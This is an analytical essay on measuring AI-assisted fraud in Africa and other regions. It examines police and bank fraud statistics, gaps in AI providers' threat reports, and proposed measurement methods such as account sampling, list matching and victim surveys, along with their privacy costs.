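The assessment reports that cybercrime losses in Africa rose from $192 million in 2024 to $484 million in 2025, and identified victims rose from 35,000 to 87,000. These totals almost certainly come from two police operations. INTERPOL's *Major cybercrime operation nets 1,006 suspects* (2024) links Operation Serengeti to more than 35,000 victims and nearly $193 million in losses. For the 2025 follow-up, Serengeti 2.0, INTERPOL's *African authorities dismantle massive cybercrime and fraud networks, recover millions* (2025) reports nearly 88,000 victims,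 and CyberScoop's *Interpol-led crackdown disrupts cybercrime networks in Africa* reports $485 million in losses.

One cryptocurrency scheme in Zambia, which cost 65,000 victims an estimated $300 million, accounts for the whole increase. Without it, Serengeti 2.0 would have involved about 23,000 victims and $185 million in losses, both lower than in the first operation. INTERPOL's assessment attributes the rise in victims mainly to AI-facilitated scams, stolen login details and automated deception, but its account of the Zambian scheme mentions adverts and apps, not AI.

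The latest operation, Serengeti III, ran from June to August 2026. Police identified 65,929 victims and losses of more than $385 million, according to INTERPOL's *Cybercrime crackdown in Africa nets 1,462 arrests, recovers over USD 105 million* (2026). It would be just as misleading to conclude from a comparison with Serengeti 2.0 that African cybercrime fell by a fifth.

INTERPOL's assessment reports that SIM-swap fraud in Kenya "surged by 327 per cent" in 2025, citing an article about Safaricom's investigations. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2025), which has the same headline as the cited article, reports that those investigations rose from 11 to 47, an increase of 327% but only 36 cases. The assessment also mentions more than 123,000 fraudulent SIM cards and $3.8 million in stolen money, but neither figure appears in allAfrica's article. If both are right, the average loss was about $31 per SIM.

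The true totals are probably much higher than the police totals. INTERPOL's assessment cites estimates of at least $5 billion in direct damage across Africa in 2025, about ten times the reported losses. Its section on ransomware reports that 89% of the countries surveyed called under-reporting a widespread problem. They gave causes including missing reporting systems, fear for organisations' reputations and a lack of forensic skills.

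### Nigerian and Kenyan counts

The Nigeria Inter-Bank Settlement System (NIBSS), which processes payments between banks, compiles fraud cases from financial institutions. According to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), it counted 67,518 cases and ₦25.85 billion (about $17 million) in losses in 2025, down from 70,111 cases and ₦52.26 billion in 2024.

Excluding a single 2024 incident, digital payment fraud losses in Nigeria rose by 22% in 2025. Total losses appear to have halved because that incident accounted for ₦31.1 billion of the 2024 total, according to ITEdgeNews' *Digital payment fraud losses in Nigeria drop 51% to ₦25.85bn in 2025*. The incident seems to have been a bank insider's fraud, since Enengedi's *CBN Exposes Massive Banking Fraud as N134bn Disappears* describes an internal case of about the same size.

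Legit.ng's *N25.85bn in 2025* reports that the most common fraud technique that year was social engineering, or tricking people into giving up money or information. The NIBSS figures cover money stolen through Nigerian institutions, so they exclude most of what Nigerian scammers take from foreigners.

Sharp Daily reports that Kenya's central bank recorded 353 fraud cases in 2024, with losses of KSh 1.6 billion. Mobile banking accounted for 146 of the cases and KSh 811 million of the losses, an average of about $43,000 per case. With an average that high, the count can't include many thefts from ordinary M-Pesa users.

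A Kenyan government committee on cybercrime reviewed 102 reported computer fraud cases from February to July 2026. In half of them, the funds moved through mobile money services, according to *Mobile money fraud tops cases reported in first half of 2026* (Kinyanjui, 2026). These are very few cases for a country with so many mobile payments. Even one fraudulent M-Pesa transaction in a million would mean about 37,000 cases a year.

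Kenya's national cyber response team, National KE-CIRT/CC, which is hosted by the Communications Authority, counted 2.36 billion threat events from April to June 2026 in its *Cybersecurity Report* (2026). These are technical events, such as attempts to guess passwords or exploit outdated software, and none of the report's six categories is fraud. The team carried out 358 digital investigations in the same three months.

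| Source | What it counts | Period | Number | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIBSS | Fraud reported by Nigerian financial institutions | 2025 | 67,518 cases | About $17 million |
| Central Bank of Kenya | Fraud in the financial sector | 2024 | 353 cases | About $12 million |
| Kenyan cybercrime committee | Reported computer fraud | February–July 2026 | 102 cases | Not stated |
| Kenyan cyber response team | Technical threat events | April–June 2026 | 2.36 billion events | Not counted |
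| Red Card 2.0 | Victims found in police investigations | December 2025–January 2026 | 1,247 victims | Over $45 million |
| Serengeti III | Victims found in police investigations | June–August 2026 | 65,929 victims | Over $385 million |

The security company Serianu puts Kenya's cybercrime losses at KSh 29.9 billion, according to allAfrica's *Kenya*. That is almost 19 times the central bank's figure. Serianu has an interest in a high estimate because it sells protection against cybercrime, but its figure also covers more kinds of crime than the bank's. None of these counts separates out cases in which the scammer used AI.

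### Do providers mainly see Africans who target foreigners?

West African romance scammers often chat in English for weeks, and their American victims can complain to the FBI. If this made the scammers easier for AI providers to find, their fraud should be among the first abuses to appear in the providers' reports. But the romance scams that OpenAI has described came from Cambodia. Gressel and colleagues found that the early messages look harmless to moderation tools, which may be one reason.

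The one Nigerian case is too little evidence to show whether OpenAI overlooks fraud against Africans. If half of all AI-assisted fraud by Africans had African victims, and OpenAI were equally likely to publish either kind, a single published case would have a 50% chance of involving non-African victims. Even if 90% of the fraud had African victims, the chance would still be 10%.

A better comparison is between similar scams. The Kenyans who sold fake investments would have needed much the same adverts, testimonials and messages from supposed experts as the Nigerian network. If they had asked ChatGPT for these, OpenAI would have had many of the same clues, apart from the questions about Latin America and hiding their location. The reports discussed here include no such case. OpenAI may have missed one or chosen not to publish it, or the Kenyan scammers may not have used ChatGPT.

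Location is also weak evidence of who is behind a scam. During Serengeti III, police in Uganda arrested 365 foreign nationals in two fraud rings that sold fake investments to pensioners in Asia (Pogorelec, 2026, *Africa cybercrime crackdown nets 1,462 arrests and over $105 million*). If these rings used ChatGPT, their network addresses could have made them look like Ugandan scammers.

#### English, Pidgin, Swahili and Sheng

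Language is probably less of an obstacle to monitoring in Nigeria and Kenya than in many other countries, because a lot of local fraud is in English. A fake bank alert in Lagos may use the same standard English as a real one.

Informal speech is harder to classify. Nigerian Pidgin takes much of its vocabulary from English but has its own grammar. In "I don send money to your number", "don" means the speaker has already sent the money, but a classifier trained on standard English could treat it as a misspelt "don't". Sheng, a Nairobi slang, mixes Swahili with English and other Kenyan languages and changes quickly. A classifier that does fairly well on translated Swahili could still misclassify a message such as "Nimetuma doo kwa number yako by mistake" ("I've sent money to your number by mistake").

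As with the parcel message in India, even a perfect translation wouldn't reveal the fraud, because people do send money to the wrong number.

#### Calls and inside information

Like the wallet scams in Bangladesh and Pakistan, many mobile money scams produce no text for an AI provider to monitor. Muthoni reports that callers also falsify their numbers so that the calls appear to come from a bank, Safaricom or the police. The phone company may be able to detect this, but an AI provider can't.

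Some scammers also seem to have inside information. RegTech Africa reports that Kenyan victims have received calls within minutes of making a deposit, and that investigators suspect bank staff and mobile money agents of collusion. A scammer who already knows the victim's name and latest deposit has less need for an AI model to make the story convincing.

Safaricom finds most fraud through customer complaints or its own monitoring, according to TechCabal's *Safaricom fires 113 employees over fraud as internal cases rise* (2025). In 2024 it introduced automated checks for high-risk SIM swaps and suspicious account access. An AI provider would learn of these cases only if Safaricom or the police shared them and had reason to suspect AI was involved.

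#### Small losses

Small losses give police and journalists less reason to investigate, so AI providers get fewer tips. But small losses are sometimes prosecuted. In 2023 a Kenyan student broke into a hospital's website and advertised a place on a medical course, for which one victim paid KSh 5,600 (about $43). Muthoni reports that a court fined the student KSh 1.9 million. The break-in at a public hospital probably mattered more to the decision to prosecute than the amount lost.

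TransUnion's *2026 H1 Top Fraud Trends* (2026) puts the median loss to fraud among Kenyan consumers at $839. This figure may be too high, since TransUnion sells fraud-prevention services and people may remember large losses better than small ones. Still, $839 is a serious loss for most Kenyans, even if an investigator in San Francisco might consider it minor.

The police operations could give AI providers tips, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among their named partners. Red Card 2.0 relied on companies and groups such as Trend Micro and TRM Labs, and Serengeti III had help from Kaspersky, Group-IB and Meta, among others. Meta has already given OpenAI leads on fraud, so it could also pass on what it learns from African police.

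### Which models African scammers use

No one appears to have measured which AI models African scammers use. The interviews by Gressel and colleagues were about scam centres in Southeast Asia. Surveys of ordinary users in Kenya or Nigeria wouldn't show which models scammers use either, because scammers may choose a model that is cheap, refuses fewer requests or is hard to trace.

Scammers can use several chatbots for free. Meta AI is built into WhatsApp, so a scammer can use it in the same app as the victim's messages. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, offers a free chatbot and also publishes open-weight models. Its largest models need expensive hardware, so scammers with only a phone would probably use DeepSeek's app or another company's service. If they used DeepSeek's app, DeepSeek could see the prompts, but OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't.

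In its October 2025 report, OpenAI mentions DeepSeek in a case about Chinese-language hackers who asked ChatGPT how to use DeepSeek to automate more of their work, so the mention is not evidence about Africa.

Suppose that half of AI-assisted scams in Kenya use ChatGPT, a quarter use Meta AI and a quarter use DeepSeek. OpenAI could then see at most half of them, however good its classifiers were, which would halve the number of Kenyan cases it published. For OpenAI to publish none, ChatGPT's share would have to be close to zero, or OpenAI would have to lose most of the remaining cases at later steps.

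### Low use of AI as an explanation

As in India and Brazil, local scammers may make little use of AI. A false reversal request takes only a few sentences to write, and SIM swaps depend mainly on personal data and access to the phone company.

INTERPOL (2026), however, reports that AI enables 55% of reported cybercrimes across Africa. If that were true of fraud, low use would be unlikely to explain the lack of published cases. But police can rarely tell from a text message whether a model wrote it, and INTERPOL calls African police forces' readiness for AI "alarmingly low". The figure also covers all cybercrime, including hacking and blackmail with fake images. It is therefore better evidence that police are worried about AI than that more than half of M-Pesa scammers use it.

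AI use probably varies a lot by type of fraud. INTERPOL's assessment describes deepfake videos of national leaders promoting fake trading platforms called "Optcoin" and "AfriQuantumX". Scammers who run investment schemes and loan apps need adverts, software and a steady supply of messages, all of which a model can provide. Low AI use is therefore a much less convincing explanation for the missing cases of these scams than for the missing cases of callers who ask for a PIN.

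As in India, police could check seized devices for signs of AI use. They seized 2,341 in Red Card 2.0 alone.

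## What a representative picture of misuse would require

A representative picture must start with a precise question. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, propose a template with four parts: who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count, and over what period. For Kenya, the question might be "Each year, how many M-Pesa users who receive a scam message lose money to a scammer who uses AI?" Checking seized phones for AI accounts would not be enough, because it would only cover scammers whom police had caught.

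Nobody can say at present whether misuse is more common per user in some countries than in others. As Mengesha and colleagues point out, a raw count of incidents mixes up how often harm happens, how many people are exposed to it and how likely anyone is to report it. Threat reports don't give the number of users in each country, so even a complete list of Kenyan cases wouldn't show whether misuse is more common per user in Kenya than in the US.

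Four methods could each supply part of a representative picture of misuse: reading a random sample of accounts, matching providers' cases against police or bank records, surveying victims, and using the same fields in every threat report. All would cost more than using the existing public databases of AI incidents, but those databases are heavily skewed towards English.

### English-language bias in incident databases

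The AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues checked it. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor held 9,218, plus 5,312 "hazards", meaning events that could plausibly lead to an incident. Both rely mainly on news reports.

*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) examined a third database, AIAAIC, in May 2024. Of its 905 incidents, 424 were in the US and 21 in India, so the US had more than 80 times as many per person. Americans probably encountered more AI systems, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. In the AI Incident Database, the most common sources were *The Guardian*, *The Verge* and *The New York Times*, and four named contributors had submitted about half the incidents.

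Researchers who use these databases give similar warnings. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) says the AI Incident Database's reports come almost exclusively from English-language media. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, cautions against treating its figures as global, because all three databases depend mostly on English sources. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies and organisations.

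More translation would only partly help. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents a multilingual dataset that draws on 674 million news articles from around the web. Its additional news collections are mainly Chinese, so it probably covers Chinese incidents much better than those in Hausa or Bengali. It also counts an article as an incident only if the article identifies an AI system. A Bengali newspaper could report a wallet scam in full, but the dataset would leave it out if neither the victim nor the reporter knew that the scammer had used a chatbot.

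### Reading a random sample of accounts

A provider could pick accounts at random, separately for each language and country, and have native speakers review them. Unlike a threat report, the sample would include accounts that no classifier had flagged. The provider could then estimate recall, the share of misuse its classifiers catch, and use it to correct flag rates when estimating prevalence.

Suppose the readers go through 3,000 Kenyan accounts and find no abuse. If a share *p* of all Kenyan accounts were abusive, the chance of finding none would be:

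*(1 − p)^3,000*

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, so the provider could say with 95% confidence that prevalence is below about 0.1%. If there were 3 million Kenyan accounts, up to about 3,000 of them could still be abusive.

The calculation also assumes that readers recognise all the abuse they see. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to 0.2%. Since many scam messages look innocent on their own, readers need to see the whole account and know the local frauds.

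A provider can learn more from the same amount of reading by sampling flagged and unflagged accounts separately. In an invented example, a country has a million accounts, and classifiers have flagged 5,000 of them. Readers check 500 of the flagged accounts and find that 200 are abusive, which implies that about 2,000 of the 5,000 are abusive. They then check 2,500 of the 995,000 unflagged accounts and find one abusive account, which implies about 400 more. The classifiers would have caught about 2,000 of 2,400 abusive accounts, a recall of 83%.

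But that estimate depends on a single account. Allowing for chance, the classifiers could have missed from about 10 to 2,200 abusive accounts, which would put recall between more than 99% and 47%. Measuring rare abuse precisely takes much larger samples.

The number of abusive accounts is also a poor measure of harm. The developer of Mali's surveillance system used one subscription, and a random sample of 3,000 accounts would almost certainly miss it. Sampling messages instead would give more weight to heavy users such as the dating-app studio, so a provider would ideally sample both. Neither method would cover open-weight models or customers whose content the provider doesn't keep.

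Accounts are also hard to sort because the operator, the language and the victims often point to different countries. A provider would have to record the operator's apparent country, the prompt language and the output language separately, and ask reviewers to note where the victims seemed to be.

The main requirement is people's time. Reviewing 3,000 accounts at ten minutes each takes 500 hours, so doing this for thirty combinations of language and country would take 15,000 hours, or a year's work for about eight people. OpenAI or Anthropic could afford that, though they might struggle to recruit and vet enough people who read Kinyarwanda or Sheng.

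### Matching two lists

A provider can't tell from a sample of its accounts how much fraud happens outside its service. To estimate that, it could compare its cases with a list from the police or a bank. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

Suppose a provider has 200 fraud cases from one country, the police have 500, and 10 cases are on both lists. The police found 10 of the provider's 200 cases, or 5%. If they also found 5% of all cases, their 500 must come from a total of 10,000:

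*200 × 500 ÷ 10 = 10,000*

With only 10 matches, chance alone means the total could be anywhere from about 5,400 to 21,000. The bigger problem is the assumption that being on one list makes a case no more or less likely to be on the other.

If the same kinds of cases tend to appear on both lists, the estimate is too low. Suppose there are actually 10,000 cases, of which 2,000 are large. The provider finds 160 large cases and 40 small ones, and the police find 400 large and 100 small. Even if the two work independently within each group, they will have about 32 cases in common, nearly all of them large. The formula then gives about 3,100, less than a third of the true number, because most small cases are on neither list.

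If the lists cover different kinds of fraud, the estimate is too high. Suppose there are 5,000 investment scams and 5,000 mobile-wallet scams. The provider finds 180 investment scams and 20 wallet scams, while the police find 50 and 450. The two lists would have only about four cases in common, and the formula would give 25,000 scams instead of the actual 10,000. Overestimation is probably the more serious risk for M-Pesa or bKash fraud, since many wallet scammers work by phone and leave an AI provider nothing to find.

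Poor matching also pushes the estimate up. The provider may identify a scammer by an email address, while the police identify the same person by a bank account. If they recognise only five of the 10 shared cases, the estimate doubles to 20,000. Tips between companies can push the estimate down. A case that OpenAI found through a lead from WhatsApp will be on both companies' lists, so a comparison between them would have to exclude it.

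The police list also includes fraud that didn't involve AI, so 10,000 is an estimate of all fraud. If police could establish that 100 of their 500 cases involved AI, the estimate for AI-assisted fraud would be 200 × 100 ÷ 10, or 2,000. Few police forces record this, but Israel's anti-money-laundering authority has begun to. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the authority tells banks and other reporting bodies to file a report when generative AI or a deepfake gives rise to suspicion, and that it can identify those reports later.

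A third list, such as a messaging company's, would let statisticians check whether two of the lists depend on each other. The difficulty in matching lists is mostly legal and organisational, because the organisations have to agree on what counts as one case and find a lawful way to compare identifiers.

### Who already shares fraud data

Part of the infrastructure for comparing identifiers already exists. The Global Signal Exchange collects "signals" of fraud, such as suspicious web addresses, and passes them between companies and public bodies. Oxford Information Labs runs it with support from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, a non-profit. According to the Alliance's *Update on the Global Signal Exchange* (2025), members can choose who receives their data, and the exchange held 135 million signals in March 2025. By July 2026 it held more than 1.3 billion, according to Cifas (2026), the UK's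 fraud prevention service, which joined that month.

The named members of the Global Signal Exchange (GSE) include Google, Meta and Microsoft. GovTech, Singapore's technology agency, was the first government body to join (*First government agency to join the GSE*). OpenAI joined the Global Anti-Scam Alliance in December 2025, but that doesn't by itself mean that it sends signals to the exchange.

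The exchange has begun to look at fraud by region. SecurityBrief's *Global Signal Exchange unveils upgraded fraud platform* (2026) reports that the exchange can now search several countries at once, and that Oxford Information Labs presented regional data from about 28 million signals at a Southeast Asian summit in June. That is about 2% of the exchange's total a month later, while the region has more than 8% of the world's people. The 28 million may cover only a limited period, so the difference is only weak evidence that the region is under-represented.

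Other schemes have narrower purposes. Aspen Institute's *Scaling Scam Prevention Through Shared Intelligence* lists Meta's Fraud Intelligence Reciprocal Exchange, through which Meta trades signals with banks, retailers and telecoms firms, and the Beacon Network, which flags cryptocurrency addresses. It classes both as international, but that doesn't guarantee that a Kenyan savings co-operative or a Bangladeshi wallet company takes part.

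In March 2026, 11 companies signed an Industry Accord Against Online Scams and Fraud at a UN summit in Vienna. *Google has signed the Industry Accord Against Online Scams and Fraud* (Courington, 2026) lists the signatories as Google, Adobe, Amazon, Levi Strauss, LinkedIn, Match Group, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Pinterest and Target. They promised to share threat intelligence and coordinate their defences. The accord also covers prevention, resilience and public awareness, according to SecurityWeek's *Google, Meta, Microsoft Among Signatories of Pact to Combat Scams*.

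All 11 signatories of the Accord Against Online Scams & Fraud are American companies. They don't include Anthropic or any bank or mobile money service. Digital Watch's *Major tech firms pledge to fight online fraud* describes the accord as voluntary, and Privacy Guides' *Big Tech Creates “Accord Against Online Scams & Fraud”* (2026) describes it as light on technical detail. The accord may well help American companies share tips with each other, but it does less for fraud that moves through Pix, UPI or M-Pesa, because companies and central banks that haven't signed hold the most useful evidence.

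Collecting more signals wouldn't give a count of scams, because one scam network can use thousands of web addresses, while a caller who asks for a PIN uses none. Matching signals requires a few identifiers that everyone records in the same way. ACAMS, an association of financial-crime specialists, reports support for agreeing on a narrow set, such as web addresses, IP addresses and account identifiers, and testing it in small pilot projects. For Africa and South Asia, the set would also need to include mobile money numbers.

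### Asking victims

Surveys can reach people who never complained to anyone. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) surveyed 5,173 American adults, 6% of whom had lost money to a scam in 2025. Gallup estimates total losses at $68 billion, compared with $16 billion reported to the Federal Trade Commission. Only 13% of the scams were reported to the commission or federal law enforcement.

In the same survey, victims or members of their households reported that 12% of the scams involved AI or a deepfake. Since about one household in ten had been scammed, this figure is based on roughly 60 cases. Gallup warns that victims may find it hard to detect AI. They might notice a strange face in a video, but not that ChatGPT had translated a text message, so 12% is probably too low. Some victims may also mistake a good human impersonator for AI.

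Gallup's results also support the worry about matching lists. American victims told federal authorities about 20% of scams that cost $2,000 or more, but only 3% of those that cost less than $125. The average UPI fraud in India is about ₹7,500, which falls into the lower group. If victims elsewhere behave like Americans, official lists lean towards large cases, and matching them against a provider's large cases would miss most of the smaller ones.

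International surveys cover more places. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Global State of Scams* (2026) surveyed 58,900 adults in 42 markets and found that 9% had lost money in the past year and 3% had reported a scam to the authorities. The alliance's separate survey of 13 Asian markets found that 9% had lost money and 4% had made a report.

These results depend on how the survey is done. A year earlier, Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Global Scams on the Rise* (2025) put the share who had lost money at 23%. That share is unlikely to have fallen by more than half in a year, so a change in the questions or the sample is a more likely explanation. Opinions about scams are also no substitute for data on how many people lost money. In LSEG's *After the scam* (2026), 71% of adults believed that financial scams were increasing.

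A national survey would need a large sample to estimate how often AI was involved. If 9% of 2,000 people had lost money, and 12% of those 180 victims reported that AI was involved, the margin of error on the 12% would be almost five percentage points either way. The survey would also be more expensive because interviewers would have to reach people who don't read well or use the internet, such as the rural audience for the Bangladeshi fake news.

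The survey could ask victims to share the messages they received instead of asking them to guess. OpenAI has already matched published articles to text from its models, so it could try the same with scam messages from a random sample of consenting victims. It could then check whether it had banned the accounts behind any matches. This would help estimate how often scammers use ChatGPT and how often OpenAI catches them, at least for recent messages that the scammers hadn't rewritten, but it wouldn't work for phone calls.

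### The same fields in every threat report

The easiest improvement would be for providers to fill in a short form for each case they publish. Some fields would be blank even for the Date Bait scam, which is one of the best-described frauds.

| Field | What it would help establish | Date Bait, from OpenAI's report |
|---|---|---|
| Target country | Who was harmed | Indonesia |
| Language | Whether detection worked in the victims' language | Indonesian and Chinese |
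| Payment rail | Which companies could trace the money | Bank transfer and digital wallet, no companies named |
| Platform | Who else could have noticed | Social media adverts, Telegram |
| Lead | Whether the provider found the case itself | Not stated |
| Total accounts banned | Size of the operation | A cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer |

Each field should distinguish "unknown" from "withheld". When a report leaves out the victims' country, as in five of the eight OpenAI frauds counted earlier, readers can't tell whether investigators didn't know it or chose not to publish it. The lead field should also record whether the provider's own systems had flagged the accounts before a tip arrived. That information would have settled much of the uncertainty about the Mexican breach.

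The AI incident databases are hard to compare because nobody agreed on their fields in advance. Agarwal and Nene found only six fields that matched between AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database, and the AI Incident Database didn't record the country.

Investigators already collect most of this information, so the form would take little extra time. But it would describe only the cases a provider chooses to publish. Providers could partly make up for this by publishing a breakdown of all their bans by country, language and reason, along with the number of active accounts in each country. Readers could then convert Anthropic's 11.4 million bans into rates and compare those with the results of a random sample. Another risk is that readers could use the forms to rank countries by misuse, when a country with many cases might simply have better investigators.

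### What the law requires

No law requires anything like that form. The EU's AI Act comes closest. Under Article 55, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European AI Office "without undue delay" or face fines. Article 73 sets deadlines for reporting incidents with high-risk AI systems.

Neither is likely to produce a count of scams. Mengesha and colleagues object that the Act's definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that most people would call serious. A model that translates a scammer's messages is also working as intended, so a provider could argue that it had not malfunctioned. The reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them.

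Schwab and colleagues compared the rules in 20 jurisdictions, excluding the US and China. Outside the EU, they found no binding duty in force for AI providers to report serious incidents. Nigeria, South Africa, Chile and Peru had no reporting duty for anyone. Kenya had a commitment in a strategy document, and Brazil's main proposals were in a bill that had been before the legislature for more than three years. In the US, California's law and a New York law that takes effect in 2027 cover only a few developers and harms such as catastrophes, security breaches and loss of control over a model.

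India has more reporting rules than anywhere else in the sample outside the EU, but none of them applies to companies that build models. Its 2026 rules require online intermediaries to report certain crimes or lose their protection from liability for what users post. CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency, requires organisations to report cyber incidents. According to Mondaq, this duty dates from 2022, and the agency's new AI blueprint repeats it.

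India's government is planning a national AI incident database. Schwab and colleagues report that the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) attach no penalties to it, so that organisations won't be afraid to report. According to New Kerala's *India's "Techno-Legal" AI Framework Aims to Balance Innovation and Safety* (2026), a January 2026 white paper from the government's Principal Scientific Adviser also proposes the database, which would track safety failures and security breaches. Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure* describes related plans for sectors such as telecoms and power, with an emphasis on system failures and unexpected results.

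A digital arrest fits none of these descriptions well. The database could still become a useful second list for matching if India added a fraud category and connected the database to the cybercrime portal. But without penalties, a company has little reason to report a scam that nobody else has noticed.

Even if every provider reported fully, each would describe only its own service. Schwab and colleagues found no body in their sample responsible for combining reports from different providers. If a gang in Lagos writes adverts with ChatGPT, builds a website with Claude and answers victims with DeepSeek, each company sees a small case or none. Some financial regulators already require firms to group related incidents and look for a common cause, an approach that AI misuse reporting could copy.

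### Privacy, surveillance and wrongful bans

Reviewing randomly chosen accounts means reading the conversations of people who have done nothing to justify the intrusion. If 0.1% of accounts were abusive, about 2,997 of every 3,000 reviewed would belong to legitimate users, some of whom ask chatbots about their health, marriages or legal problems.

A provider can considerably reduce the privacy risk. Software can remove names and numbers before anyone reads the text, and a system like Anthropic's Clio can spare staff from reading most conversations. The provider can then publish totals only for countries with enough accounts, and add a small random number to each total so that nobody can work out whether a particular person is included.

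These protections limit what a sample can show. Random noise of ten accounts either way barely changes a total of 4,000 bans, but it would swamp a count of three abusive accounts found in a sample. Clio leaves out geography, so it couldn't be used to compare countries, and a summary can omit the detail that reveals a scam. A reasonable compromise would be to have software review most of the sample and people read a small part of it in full, to measure what the software misses.

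Privacy is easier to protect when matching lists. Cryptographic methods let a provider and a bank find the phone numbers they have in common without revealing the others. Scrambling each number with a standard formula doesn't keep them private, because a computer can scramble every possible Kenyan mobile number the same way and look for matches.

Equal samples would also put people in smaller markets under closer watch. If a provider had 3 million accounts in Kenya and 100 million in the US, and read 3,000 from each, it would read one in 1,000 Kenyan accounts and about one in 33,000 American accounts. The results could also attract requests for user files from intelligence services like Mali's, because the provider would already have sorted its users by country and language.

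People in Kenya also lose out when nobody checks whether monitoring protects them, but that doesn't entitle an American company to decide for them. Local data-protection authorities and consumer groups could help set the rules, and the provider could delete the sample after counting and refuse to give governments individual records from it. This arrangement works less well where the data-protection authority isn't independent. It is also unclear what people reading the sample should do when they find a scam in progress. Ignoring it would be hard to defend, so users should know that the sample can lead to a ban.

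Publishing more detail might help criminals. If a provider reported that its recall was 60% in English and 20% in Hausa, scammers would know which language to use. Providers could give exact figures to vetted researchers and publish broad ranges after they have had time to improve detection. The proposed fields carry less risk. Scammers already know which payment rail they used, and "tip from another company" doesn't identify a confidential source.

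Small companies have a stronger case than OpenAI or Anthropic for objecting to the cost. But a small company could sample a few countries each year in rotation, or several could share a team of readers.

More searching could also lead to more wrongful bans, especially in languages where reviewers are scarce. Random samples partly remedy this because they measure both missed abuse and legitimate accounts wrongly flagged. In the earlier example, 300 of the 500 flagged accounts were legitimate. Without the sample, the provider would have learned this only from users who appealed.

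Shared lists are more dangerous because one company's mistake can spread to all the others. If a gang forced someone to hand over a bank account, that person could lose access to a digital wallet, a messaging app and a chatbot on the same day. Members of an exchange could treat a signal as a reason to review an account but not as sufficient grounds to close it, and could delete signals after a fixed period. People would also need a way to appeal in their own language to someone who can correct the entry for every company that received it.
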